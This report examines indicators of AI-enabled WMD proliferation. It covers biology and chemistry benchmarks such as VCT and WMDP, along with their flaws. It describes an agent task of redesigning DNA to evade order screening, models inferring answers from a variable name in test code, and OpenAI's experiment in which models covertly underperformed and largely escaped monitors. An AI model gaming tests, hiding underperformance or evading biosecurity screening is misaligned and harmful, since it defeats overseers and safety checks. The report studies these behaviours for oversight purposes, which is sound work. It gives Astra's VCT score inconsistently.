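# Indicators of AI-Enabled Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction

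## What a proliferation indicator is and how to judge one

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which governments also call CBRN weapons. The definition dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) reprints the wording. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the ability to make them, to more states, groups or individuals.

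*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), in which the Federation of American Scientists summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, describes two ways artificial intelligence could contribute to that spread. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may give more people access to biological knowledge and help with troubleshooting. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts, may extend what skilled people can attempt. A measure that detects the first effect can miss the second.

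An indicator is something observable whose changes people treat as evidence that a risk has changed. Examples include a chatbot's score on a virology exam, the number of suspicious orders a DNA manufacturer receives, and police seizures of radioactive material. Nobody can directly observe the probability that someone will build a weapon, so it has to be inferred from indicators like these. An indicator's value depends on how sound that inference is.

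### From intent to a usable weapon

Anyone who wants to use a weapon of mass destruction needs intent, knowledge and materials, and must be able to produce and deliver the weapon. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides this path into two phases for pathogens and toxins. Planning and design runs from the first idea through information-gathering and, in some cases, the design of a modified organism. Physical execution covers acquiring materials, laboratory work, weaponisation and release. The sequence is a simplification, because people go back, repeat steps or take them in a different order. How much each stage matters also depends on the weapon. Few states can produce the fissile material for a nuclear bomb, whereas a biological weapon depends heavily on hands-on skill in production.

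| Stage | What the actor does | Where signals appear |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Decides to seek a weapon; chooses a type or target | Extremist forums, records of plots, some conversations with chatbots |
| Knowledge | Gathers information, plans the work, perhaps designs an agent | Benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models), tests of design tools, AI companies' misuse reports |
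| Materials | Obtains agents, ingredients and equipment | Orders for synthetic DNA, dark web markets (on websites reachable only through software that hides the location of host and visitor), trafficking records |
| Production | Makes and tests the agent or device | Laboratory trials of people working with AI help, inspection of laboratories |
| Delivery | Releases or detonates the weapon | Records of attacks, disease surveillance |

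Signals from the knowledge stage are hard to interpret because, as Batalis observes, malicious and legitimate users rely on the same underlying science. A student and a would-be poisoner, for example, may ask identical questions. Physical work leaves more evidence with sellers, carriers and laboratory managers. In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a 2024 study by the research organisation MITRE, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues therefore name the move from computer to laboratory as a key area to monitor, and give the ordering of suspect DNA as an example.

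Other proposals focus on the same part of the path. The US National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests searching commercial data for unusual purchases of DNA synthesis equipment and growth media. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) considers using AI to monitor laboratory activity and classify goods under export controls. Even here, there is usually a possible innocent explanation. A jump in purchases of growth media could come from a vaccine manufacturer with a new contract.

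### Capability, attempts and completed acts

Indicators also differ in what they track. A benchmark score measures a capability available to anyone who can use the model. A flag is an order, account or message that a screening system marks for human review because it may be part of an attempt by a particular actor. A poisoning or a seizure of smuggled material is a completed act.

Capability measures are leading indicators because they change before harm becomes possible or likely. Counts of attacks are lagging indicators because they change only after someone has acted. Flagged attempts fall in between, because the flag comes after someone has decided to try but may still come before the harm.

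Public health has long used this distinction. CDC, the US public health agency, uses heart disease as an example in its guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems. Officials can track tobacco policy, then smoking, then cholesterol, then abnormal stress tests, then angina and finally deaths. If an illness takes years to appear, data on exposure can be more useful than a fast count of cases. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, points out that health systems often identify an outbreak late, after it has begun to spread.

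Using one kind of evidence to draw conclusions about another requires extra assumptions. A rise in capability leads to attempts only if somebody wants a weapon, and most attempts may fail. Inferring capability from the number of attacks is just as unreliable, because recorded attacks are so rare that their number could stay flat for years while the means of carrying one out became much easier to obtain.

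A leading indicator can also reach its audience late. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used AI models created in 2022. Such a measurement may come before the harm, but by the time officials act on it, people may be using models several generations newer.

### The tests of a good indicator

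Seven tests help determine how much weight an indicator deserves: validity, sensitivity, false positives, lead time, coverage, a known denominator and resistance to manipulation. CDC's guidelines include versions of most of these tests, and disease surveillance has worked examples that weapons monitoring mostly lacks.

An indicator is valid if it changes when the risk changes. The main difficulty here is that a model can produce a plausible technical answer that a reader lacks the equipment or practical skill to use in a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists warns against assuming either that impressive output means real-world ability or that today's practical obstacles will last. A benchmark can also lose its validity over time, because it can no longer measure improvement once the best models score near the top.

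Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects. In Kentucky in 1983, health officials found nine more cases of hepatitis A by soliciting reports than they would have by waiting for doctors to report. Measuring sensitivity requires a count of true cases from outside the system, which epidemiologists take from medical records or disease registries. No register of would-be weapon makers exists, but developers can plant test cases and see how many their system catches. This measures the system's sensitivity only to the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of.

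False positives are alarms triggered by something harmless, and they do more harm than wasting time. The US government's BioWatch programme, which samples city air for biological agents, repeatedly gave alarms for microbes that occur there naturally. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. Loosening a system's criteria to catch more true cases tends to produce more false positives, a trade-off CDC also notes in disease surveillance.

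Lead time is the interval between the signal and the harm, and it matters only if someone can act in that time. CDC cites a study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in which the typical case reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began. By then the infection had had time to spread to a second and third set of people, so the surveillance, though accurate, was too slow to stop transmission. In a separate CDC framework for detecting outbreaks early, evaluators weigh timeliness against the cost of investigating false alarms.

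Coverage is the part of the relevant activity that a system can observe. Batalis finds that most US oversight of biological research depends on federal funding, so officials see little of the privately funded work. Screening of DNA orders has a similar gap because, the Belfer Center notes, US rules do not bind every private provider. When coverage is partial, a low count may mean that little activity is happening, or that it is happening where the system cannot observe it.

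Counts also need a denominator, the total from which they are drawn. If an AI company closes 50 accounts over weapons questions in one quarter and 100 in the next, either misuse or the number of users may have doubled. Without a denominator, nobody can estimate the base rate, the share of examined cases that are what analysts are looking for. CDC advises taking the denominator from a consistent source when measuring trends.

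Resistance to manipulation has no real counterpart in CDC's guidelines, because few patients try to evade disease surveillance, whereas weapon makers have good reason to hide. One of the hypothetical offenders in the MITRE study is a graduate student who works on legitimate projects and conceals an interest in pathogens from colleagues. People who know that someone is watching may give up, move to another service or word their requests more carefully. All three responses lower the number of flags, but only giving up lowers the risk. AI developers can also distort an indicator, for instance by training a model on the questions that evaluators use.

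### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the detector's accuracy and, more than most people expect, on the base rate.

Suppose that an AI company has 100 million users and that one in a million of them is malicious, or 100 in total. (This rate is an assumption; nobody has measured the real one.) A detector that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 malicious users and 999,999 harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 1,000,098 flags, of which about one in 10,100 would be correct.

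In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of harmless users that the detector wrongly flags, then:

predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When malicious users are very rare, the share of flags that are true depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, *f*. Raising the sensitivity in the example from 99% to 100% adds one true flag. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% leaves about 10,100 flags, of which one in 102 is true. For half the flags to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate.

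The detector in the example is still somewhat useful because it narrows the search from 100 million people to one million and misses only one offender. A second, independent signal could narrow it further. But a company that reported its million flags as a million attempts to build weapons would overstate the number of attempts by a factor of about 10,000.

A detector that performs badly on individuals may still track a trend. It flags a share of all users equal to *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. If *s* and *f* stay constant, that share changes only when *p* changes, so a rise in that share reflects a rise in malicious use even though most of the flags are false. CDC makes a narrower version of this point, that a surveillance system with low sensitivity can still monitor trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant.

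False positives limit the method more than missed cases do. If the number of malicious users in the example doubled to 200, the total would rise from 1,000,098 flags to 1,000,196. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 1,000, enough to hide the increase of 98. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01% would add about 10,000 flags, a hundred times the effect of the doubling. For tracking a trend in something very rare, a detector that caught only a tenth of malicious users but hardly ever flagged anyone else would work better, because the same doubling would raise its total from about 10 flags to about 20.

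Error rates seldom stay constant for long. CDC lists heightened awareness and new diagnostic tests among the things that can produce an apparent change in disease, and outbreak investigators often begin by checking for such artefacts. Apparent AI misuse could change for similar reasons, for example if a company installs a new version of its screening software, or if a news story about chatbots and bioweapons prompts thousands of curious people to put such questions to a chatbot.

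### MITRE's indicators of 2024

The MITRE study, published in February 2024, was an early attempt to derive indicators systematically. Its sponsor was the biosecurity and counterproliferation centre of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, though the views are the authors' own. LaLonde and colleagues covered the production of biological agents but not their delivery. They combined four kinds of actor (an untrained "dabbler", a violent non-state group, a disgruntled graduate student and a state) with several goals, from obtaining a known pathogen to creating a new one, and asked what AI would add in each case.

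The team judged that AI shortened timelines and lowered barriers but was "highly unlikely" to give an unskilled dabbler dramatic capabilities. Chatbots might help such a person find and grow a known agent, but the person would still lack practical skill, equipment and money. In September 2023 a team member questioned Bard, then Google's chatbot, about protein design. The team concluded that its answers would save a user at most a few hours compared with ordinary web searches.

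That judgement is now dated. It concerned the chatbots of 2023, and the paper recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. The paper also cited OpenAI's rating of the CBRN risk from its models as "low". OpenAI later rated its model o3 as "medium", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

For violent non-state groups, LaLonde and colleagues proposed four signs that a group might be able to use AI to develop a biological weapon:

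- leaders willing to use such a weapon to cause mass casualties;
- access to people with expertise in fields such as microbiology or machine learning;
- substantial organisational, material and financial support;
- possibly, ties to a state.

They closed with nine developments that should prompt a fresh look at the risk:

- wider availability and use of benchtop machines that synthesise DNA;
- chatbots linked to biological design tools, so that the tools become easier to use;
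- design tools combined with robotics and high-throughput testing;
- easier access to agents and equipment through cloud laboratories, which customers control remotely;
- accuracy above 90% in tools that predict protein folding or binding;
- a tenfold fall in the experimental effort of editing genomes precisely to modify human performance;
- better computer models of organisms closely related to known pathogens;
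- states with the relevant resources, skill and materials becoming leaders in AI models, data and computing power;
- states building an advanced bioeconomy, including large-scale biomanufacturing.

Several of these follow from bottlenecks found earlier in the study. MITRE's own computational biologists had needed up to 80 person-hours to install certain protein design tools, so a chatbot that operated the tools for the user would remove that obstacle. Protein design succeeded only 20 to 50% of the time, which left a great deal of laboratory testing, so accuracy above 90% would remove much of that work. A sound way to choose a leading indicator is to ask what currently stops an actor and then watch for that obstacle to weaken.

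The list does less well on the other tests. Only two of the nine items, the accuracy of protein tools and the effort of genome editing, include a number, so analysts could disagree about whether any of the other seven had occurred. All nine concern capability, and none would reveal an attempt. The item on biomanufacturing would also produce many false positives, because countries build such industries for medicine and trade.

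The four signs for non-state groups have a different weakness. A group that showed all four would be worth watching even if it had never used a chatbot, so an agency that found them would still not know whether AI had made any difference. The signs also don't distinguish groups that succeed from groups that fail. LaLonde and colleagues name al-Qa'ida, Islamic State and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as organisations that showed interest in acquiring and using such weapons, and add that no non-state group has yet carried out a large-scale biological attack.

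## The Virology Capabilities Test and other biology benchmarks

The MITRE team judged Bard by questioning it and reading the answers. A benchmark makes that exercise repeatable because every model gets the same questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the developer of the Grok models) use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the research nonprofit SecureBio introduced in April 2025. VCT measures how well a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments. It is a leading indicator and belongs to the knowledge stage of the path to a weapon.

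### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up from colleagues and from their own failures. A model that can recite a textbook may lack this knowledge and be unable to help someone whose cell culture has died. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

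That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover virology methods that could be misused and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that each scenario comes with four to ten statements, and that a model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

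Under this all-or-nothing rule, a person or model can judge most statements correctly and still score low, and a modest gain in accuracy on single statements produces a large gain on the test. If each of *n* statements is judged correctly with probability *q*, and the judgements are independent, the expected score is *qⁿ*. With six statements, someone who judges 78% of them correctly would score about 23%, and someone who judges 91% correctly would score about 57%.

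For a human baseline, 36 virologists answered questions that SecureBio had matched to their stated specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. SecureBio then compared each model with each expert on that expert's questions, so that questions outside an expert's specialties did not count against them.

In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on their own questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Models could therefore outperform the typical virologist on these questions 14 months before the test was published.

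### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Later scores come from SecureBio's tests of unreleased models and from system cards or model cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safeguards. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an independent tracker, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two more scores. SpaceXAI published its figures in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. SecureBio has published results for OpenAI's models in its report on GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

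| Date | Model | VCT score | Question set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | Full | SecureBio |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | Full | SecureBio |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Not stated | TakeoverBench |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Multimodal; number of questions not stated | *Section 2* |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Multimodal; number of questions not stated | *Section 2* |
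| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | Full | SecureBio |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | Not stated | SecureBio |
| Mid-2026 | Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | Multimodal; number of questions not stated | SpaceXAI |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Multimodal; number of questions not stated | SpaceXAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | Full | OpenAI |

The most reliable trend comes from a single tester, SecureBio. Its own results for OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% for o3 to 52.0% for GPT-5.5, about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, an increase of 14 points in 17 months. The Astra figure leaves out questions that the model refused, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

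SpaceXAI's reported VCT score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's card for Astra, published about three weeks after Grok 4.6 came out, which describes 57.8% as the highest score SecureBio had observed. SpaceXAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in production and calls the problems multimodal, but it does not state whether it used all 322 questions. SecureBio plots results for the text-only questions on a separate chart, and mixing the two sets could make a change of questions look like a change in ability. Until someone tests Grok and its rivals under the same conditions, 67.4% is best compared only with SpaceXAI's 65.5% for Grok 4.5, a gain of 1.9 points, or about six questions on the full test.

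Developers also draw opposite conclusions from similar VCT scores. OpenAI uses VCT to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. It set the mark for VCT at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and treats Astra as "High" risk in biology and chemistry partly because the model passed that mark. SpaceXAI reports a higher score for Grok 4.6 but concludes that the model remains below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge.

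### What other tests add

Lennart Justen's 2025 study tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, including VCT's text-only questions. The best score on those questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. On several older tests of general biological knowledge, scores levelled off well short of 100%, which Justen took as a sign that the tests were saturated and that some of their questions contained errors.

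ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more ordinary laboratory work. FutureHouse inserted serious errors into published protocols and described the failed results, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. A model that beats expert virologists at choosing among statements about virology can therefore fall short of good scientists at writing a correction to a common protocol. On TroubleshootingBench, a similar test that OpenAI built from 52 unpublished protocols, Astra scored 48.4% and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

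SecureBio has written several companion tests to VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio consists of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Scores on these tests do not always rise and fall together. In SecureBio's results, GPT-6 Astra set a record on VCT but scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the pathogen test (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on World-Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%).

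SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, which tests how well AI agents (models equipped with software tools) carry out tasks, whereas the tests above examine only what models can say. The agent has to design DNA fragments that join into a target sequence, redesign them to evade the screening of DNA orders, and write code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Every model SecureBio tested beat the median biologist on all three tasks. Some models got perfect scores on the fragment and robot tasks, which rely on well-documented procedures. They did less well on evading screening, for which no published protocol exists.

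The biologists in that comparison had PhDs and at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two in coding. Every task involved programming, and the biologists fell furthest behind on coding, so part of the models' lead reflects coding skill. SecureBio confirmed in a laboratory that one model's robot scripts worked, but it cautions that ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what an attack would require and that the results do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

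### Why scores can mislead

Refusals cause the most visible distortion. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and when a model refuses a test question, evaluators cannot tell whether it knew the answer. OpenAI therefore publishes Astra's VCT score both as measured (55.8%) and with every refusal counted as a correct answer (63.1%). The difference implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio does, would give 55.8 / 92.7, or about 60.2%. The same run can thus yield three scores spanning more than seven points, half the rise in SecureBio's series since o3.

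OpenAI built a test of tacit knowledge with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on which the expert baseline is 80%. Astra scored 63.3% on the 60 questions as measured and 90.0% with refusals counted as correct, so whether it falls well below or well above the experts depends on how 16 refusals are scored.

Excluding refusals from the score can also be misleading. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the remainder, but the few questions it answered may have been the easier ones. On agentic tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then submitted a partly correct answer. It is better to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks refusal training, though outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access.

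The answer key is another source of error. A correct answer on VCT is one that a few virologists agreed on, and the average expert matched that consensus only 22.1% of the time. SecureBio takes this to mean that individuals are worse than expected at identifying the expert consensus, whereas models have learned the views of the whole field from their training data. That is plausible, but the low figure could also partly reflect questions on which competent virologists disagree. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the official one. If a tenth of the key were wrong, a perfect virologist would score about 90%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

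Leaked questions raise scores without any gain in ability. The developers share VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic card that TakeoverBench quotes. Sharing makes comparison easier, but each additional copy increases the chance that the questions end up in training data. Test software can also leak information about the answers. In one of OpenAI's protein-design evaluations, models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from sets of five, without being told how many did. OpenAI found that some versions of its model had inferred the number from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". The company has since retired that evaluation.

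A model may also recognise a test and answer badly on purpose. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. A second monitor, part of OpenAI's production system, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance.

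Both models were following instructions to underperform, so the experiment does not show whether they would do so unprompted. It does make a plateau in VCT scores weaker evidence that capability has stopped improving. Deliberate underperformance could produce a plateau or a fall in scores, but it could not easily produce the steady rise of the past two years. A rise is therefore more reliable evidence about capability than a plateau, provided that leaked questions did not cause it.

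Results also depend on the test set-up. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without OpenAI's Codex software, and the score of about 54% comes from the runs without it. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. In June, it reported 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. The gap of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores could be due to different software or a different version of the model.

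Results from different companies can diverge far more. On tests that both companies call open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and SpaceXAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5. Because both are leading models, differences in wording and grading probably explain much of the gap. SpaceXAI reports a lower score, 79.6%, for the newer Grok 4.6, even though that model improved on VCT and gained almost ten points on a different set of practical laboratory questions. Scores are most useful when the same tester gives successive models the same version of a test, with the same tools and the same treatment of refusals.

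### The dispute over threat models

Even a perfectly measured score would not establish a connection to weapons. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that any claim about AI and biological risk needs a sound threat model, meaning an account of how the technology would lead to harm, and a robust way of testing it. They reviewed the published research and found it immature on both counts. Chatbots mostly offer information, and obtaining information is only one stage of the path to an attack. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through a chatbot with success at the later stages.

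Their paper, published in December 2024, before VCT, concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. Those models are now old, but the paper's logical objection still applies. VCT shows that a model can solve a problem in a virology laboratory. To conclude that the model makes a biological weapon easier to obtain, one must also assume that such problems are what stops people from obtaining one.

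SecureBio concedes that VCT does not measure hazard as such, because it tests standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work. It also accepts "to some degree" that only someone with considerable expertise could ask such detailed questions. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and chatbots can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems virologists expect people to fail to solve without experienced help.

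This reply states the assumption but does not prove it. OpenAI relies on the same assumption when it sets its thresholds, and it calls the importance of laboratory skill and troubleshooting a hypothesis. To test that hypothesis, researchers would have to watch people attempt the laboratory work with and without AI, because more questions of the same kind cannot test it.

VCT also differs from the situation it represents, because an expert wrote each scenario and decided which details to include. A beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which observations mattered and describe them accurately. A model that answers well when an expert frames the problem might do much worse with a beginner's confused account. People with access to a capable model also may not use it. SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether they currently used language models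 in their work. All said no, although almost all expected large gains from a model that could match them on such problems.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models can already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. They disagree with Peppin and colleagues about the size of the risk, but they also want better tests, built around the tasks an attacker would have to complete.

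Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) describe one attempt to build such a test in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. They divide a biological attack into broad categories of activity, such as production, then into elements and specific tasks. For each task, they list the queries an attacker might have and turn each query into prompts for a model. An evaluator can then add up the results for each stage of the attack to see where the model would help most.

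The structure addresses a weakness in a single average score. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions in a benchmark, but whose correct answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. The average would make the model look weak and hide the danger. Conversely, if 20 questions all depend on the same skill, a small improvement in that skill can look like broad progress.

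The framework also covers matters that VCT leaves out. It distinguishes a state, which might ask about cutting-edge techniques, from a small cell of extremists that would need help with the basics. It includes non-biological work, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. It is also meant to count only uplift, the improvement in people's performance with AI over what they could achieve with other resources, usually the internet alone.

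The pilot version deals only with bacteria, so it complements VCT without replacing it. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) have since implemented it as a dataset, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. Its design still depends on informed guesswork because, as Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge, they know of nobody writing such benchmarks who has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. More realistic questions improve the threat model, but the benchmark still scores only written answers.

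### When models have passed the experts

By April 2026, ranking the leading models against virologists no longer showed whether they were improving. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken VCT, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it, and a model cannot rank higher than that. OpenAI's 31% mark has the same problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 33.6% would have passed it in October 2024, as would every later score in the table, so the mark has not distinguished between leading models for almost two years.

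Models' raw VCT scores can still rise, but they have become harder to interpret. While models were approaching expert scores, each gain meant roughly that a novice with the model was closer to having a knowledgeable colleague. There is no such reference point above the best human score. Nobody has shown how much more a model scoring 65% would help an attacker than one scoring 55%. If a lack of troubleshooting advice was once the main obstacle, models have already removed much of it, and VCT does not measure the obstacles that remain.

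An average can also conceal how much information the questions still provide. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information it provides about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right and falls to about a thirteenth of that at a 98% chance. A test on which every model scores 55% could be very informative, if all of them find every question moderately hard. But if every model gets the same 55% of the questions right and the other 45% wrong, the test reveals almost nothing about which model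 is better.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, applied this method to biology benchmarks. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information. Others still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. This suggests tracking the hard questions separately, because a large number of solved questions will dilute any change in the average score.

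Harder tests could also take their correct answers from experimental results, so that they do not depend on a panel of experts agreeing. OpenAI now uses four evaluations based on laboratory data that are relevant to its "Critical" threshold. A model would reach that threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human help. The newest three evaluations draw on unpublished data, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. In one of them, the model is given laboratory measurements for about half of a set of variants of a human protein and has to predict the rest.

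GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's mark on all four tests. On the human protein, its predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the results, up from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against a mark of 60%. On a test of whether engineered viral shells would package successfully, Astra scored 0.528, nearly identical to Sol's score, against a mark of 0.600. These tests can still show future advances, unlike the comparison with virologists. But the marks are less firmly grounded, since OpenAI describes them as preliminary and chose those for the three newest tests with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also concern what a model could add to an expert's work, so they cannot replace VCT for tracking help to less experienced people.

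Open-ended questions also make a benchmark harder, because a model has to produce an answer rather than recognise one. Experts take a long time to mark the answers, so evaluators increasingly use another model to grade them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such a grader for biology in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, and concluded that its accuracy needs more rigorous study before anyone can judge how well it works. Until then, a change in an open-ended score may come from the grader as well as from the model being tested.

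## Tests of chemistry and nuclear knowledge

Developers and governments publish much less about AI models' knowledge of chemical weapons than about their knowledge of biology, and they publish almost nothing about nuclear weapons. Tests of chemistry and nuclear knowledge, like the Virology Capabilities Test, are leading indicators and belong to the knowledge stage. They are weaker evidence of risk than biology tests because materials are a larger obstacle in both fields and the most relevant test of nuclear knowledge is secret.

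### The chemistry questions in WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which OpenAI used in its experiment on deliberate underperformance, includes a public test of hazardous chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 412 of them on chemistry; another release contains fewer. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

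Of the 412 chemistry questions, 130 test general knowledge of the relevant substances. Another 119 cover making, purifying and analysing them, and 65 cover their use. Only 41 concern obtaining materials and 15 concern avoiding detection. The other 42 are miscellaneous.

WMDP is a proxy because its designers removed sensitive questions and asked about related knowledge instead. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions. They ran this check only for biology, so it is an assumption that scores on the public chemistry questions reflect more dangerous knowledge.

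| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | SpaceXAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | SpaceXAI |

Chemistry scores started lower than biology scores but have risen faster. After an adjustment that assumes models guess at random on questions they can't answer, the chemistry scores are about 46% for GPT-4 and 80% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI ran its tests without production safeguards, so refusals probably had little effect on the Grok scores. Grok 4.6 answered about eight fewer questions correctly than Grok 4.5, a two-point drop that chance could easily explain.

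According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help a weapon maker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP was therefore most informative when models did badly on it. The overall score also doesn't show which questions a model got right. A model that only guessed at the 56 chemistry questions on obtaining materials and avoiding detection, but answered the rest of the chemistry questions correctly, would score about 90%, higher than either Grok model.

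### Comparisons with chemists

Li and colleagues' table of results lists only models, so it allows no comparison with human chemists. ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark, does include them. According to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, the models outperformed the chemists in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge their own performance. The University of Jena's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* reports that the chemists hesitated more often and questioned their own conclusions.

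Overconfidence matters for weapons risk because a beginner is less likely than a trained chemist to notice a confident wrong answer, and more likely to act on it and waste scarce material or get hurt. Average accuracy on ChemBench could therefore overstate how much a model helps beginners. The journal version of the study appeared in 2025, so the comparison does not cover the leading models of 2026.

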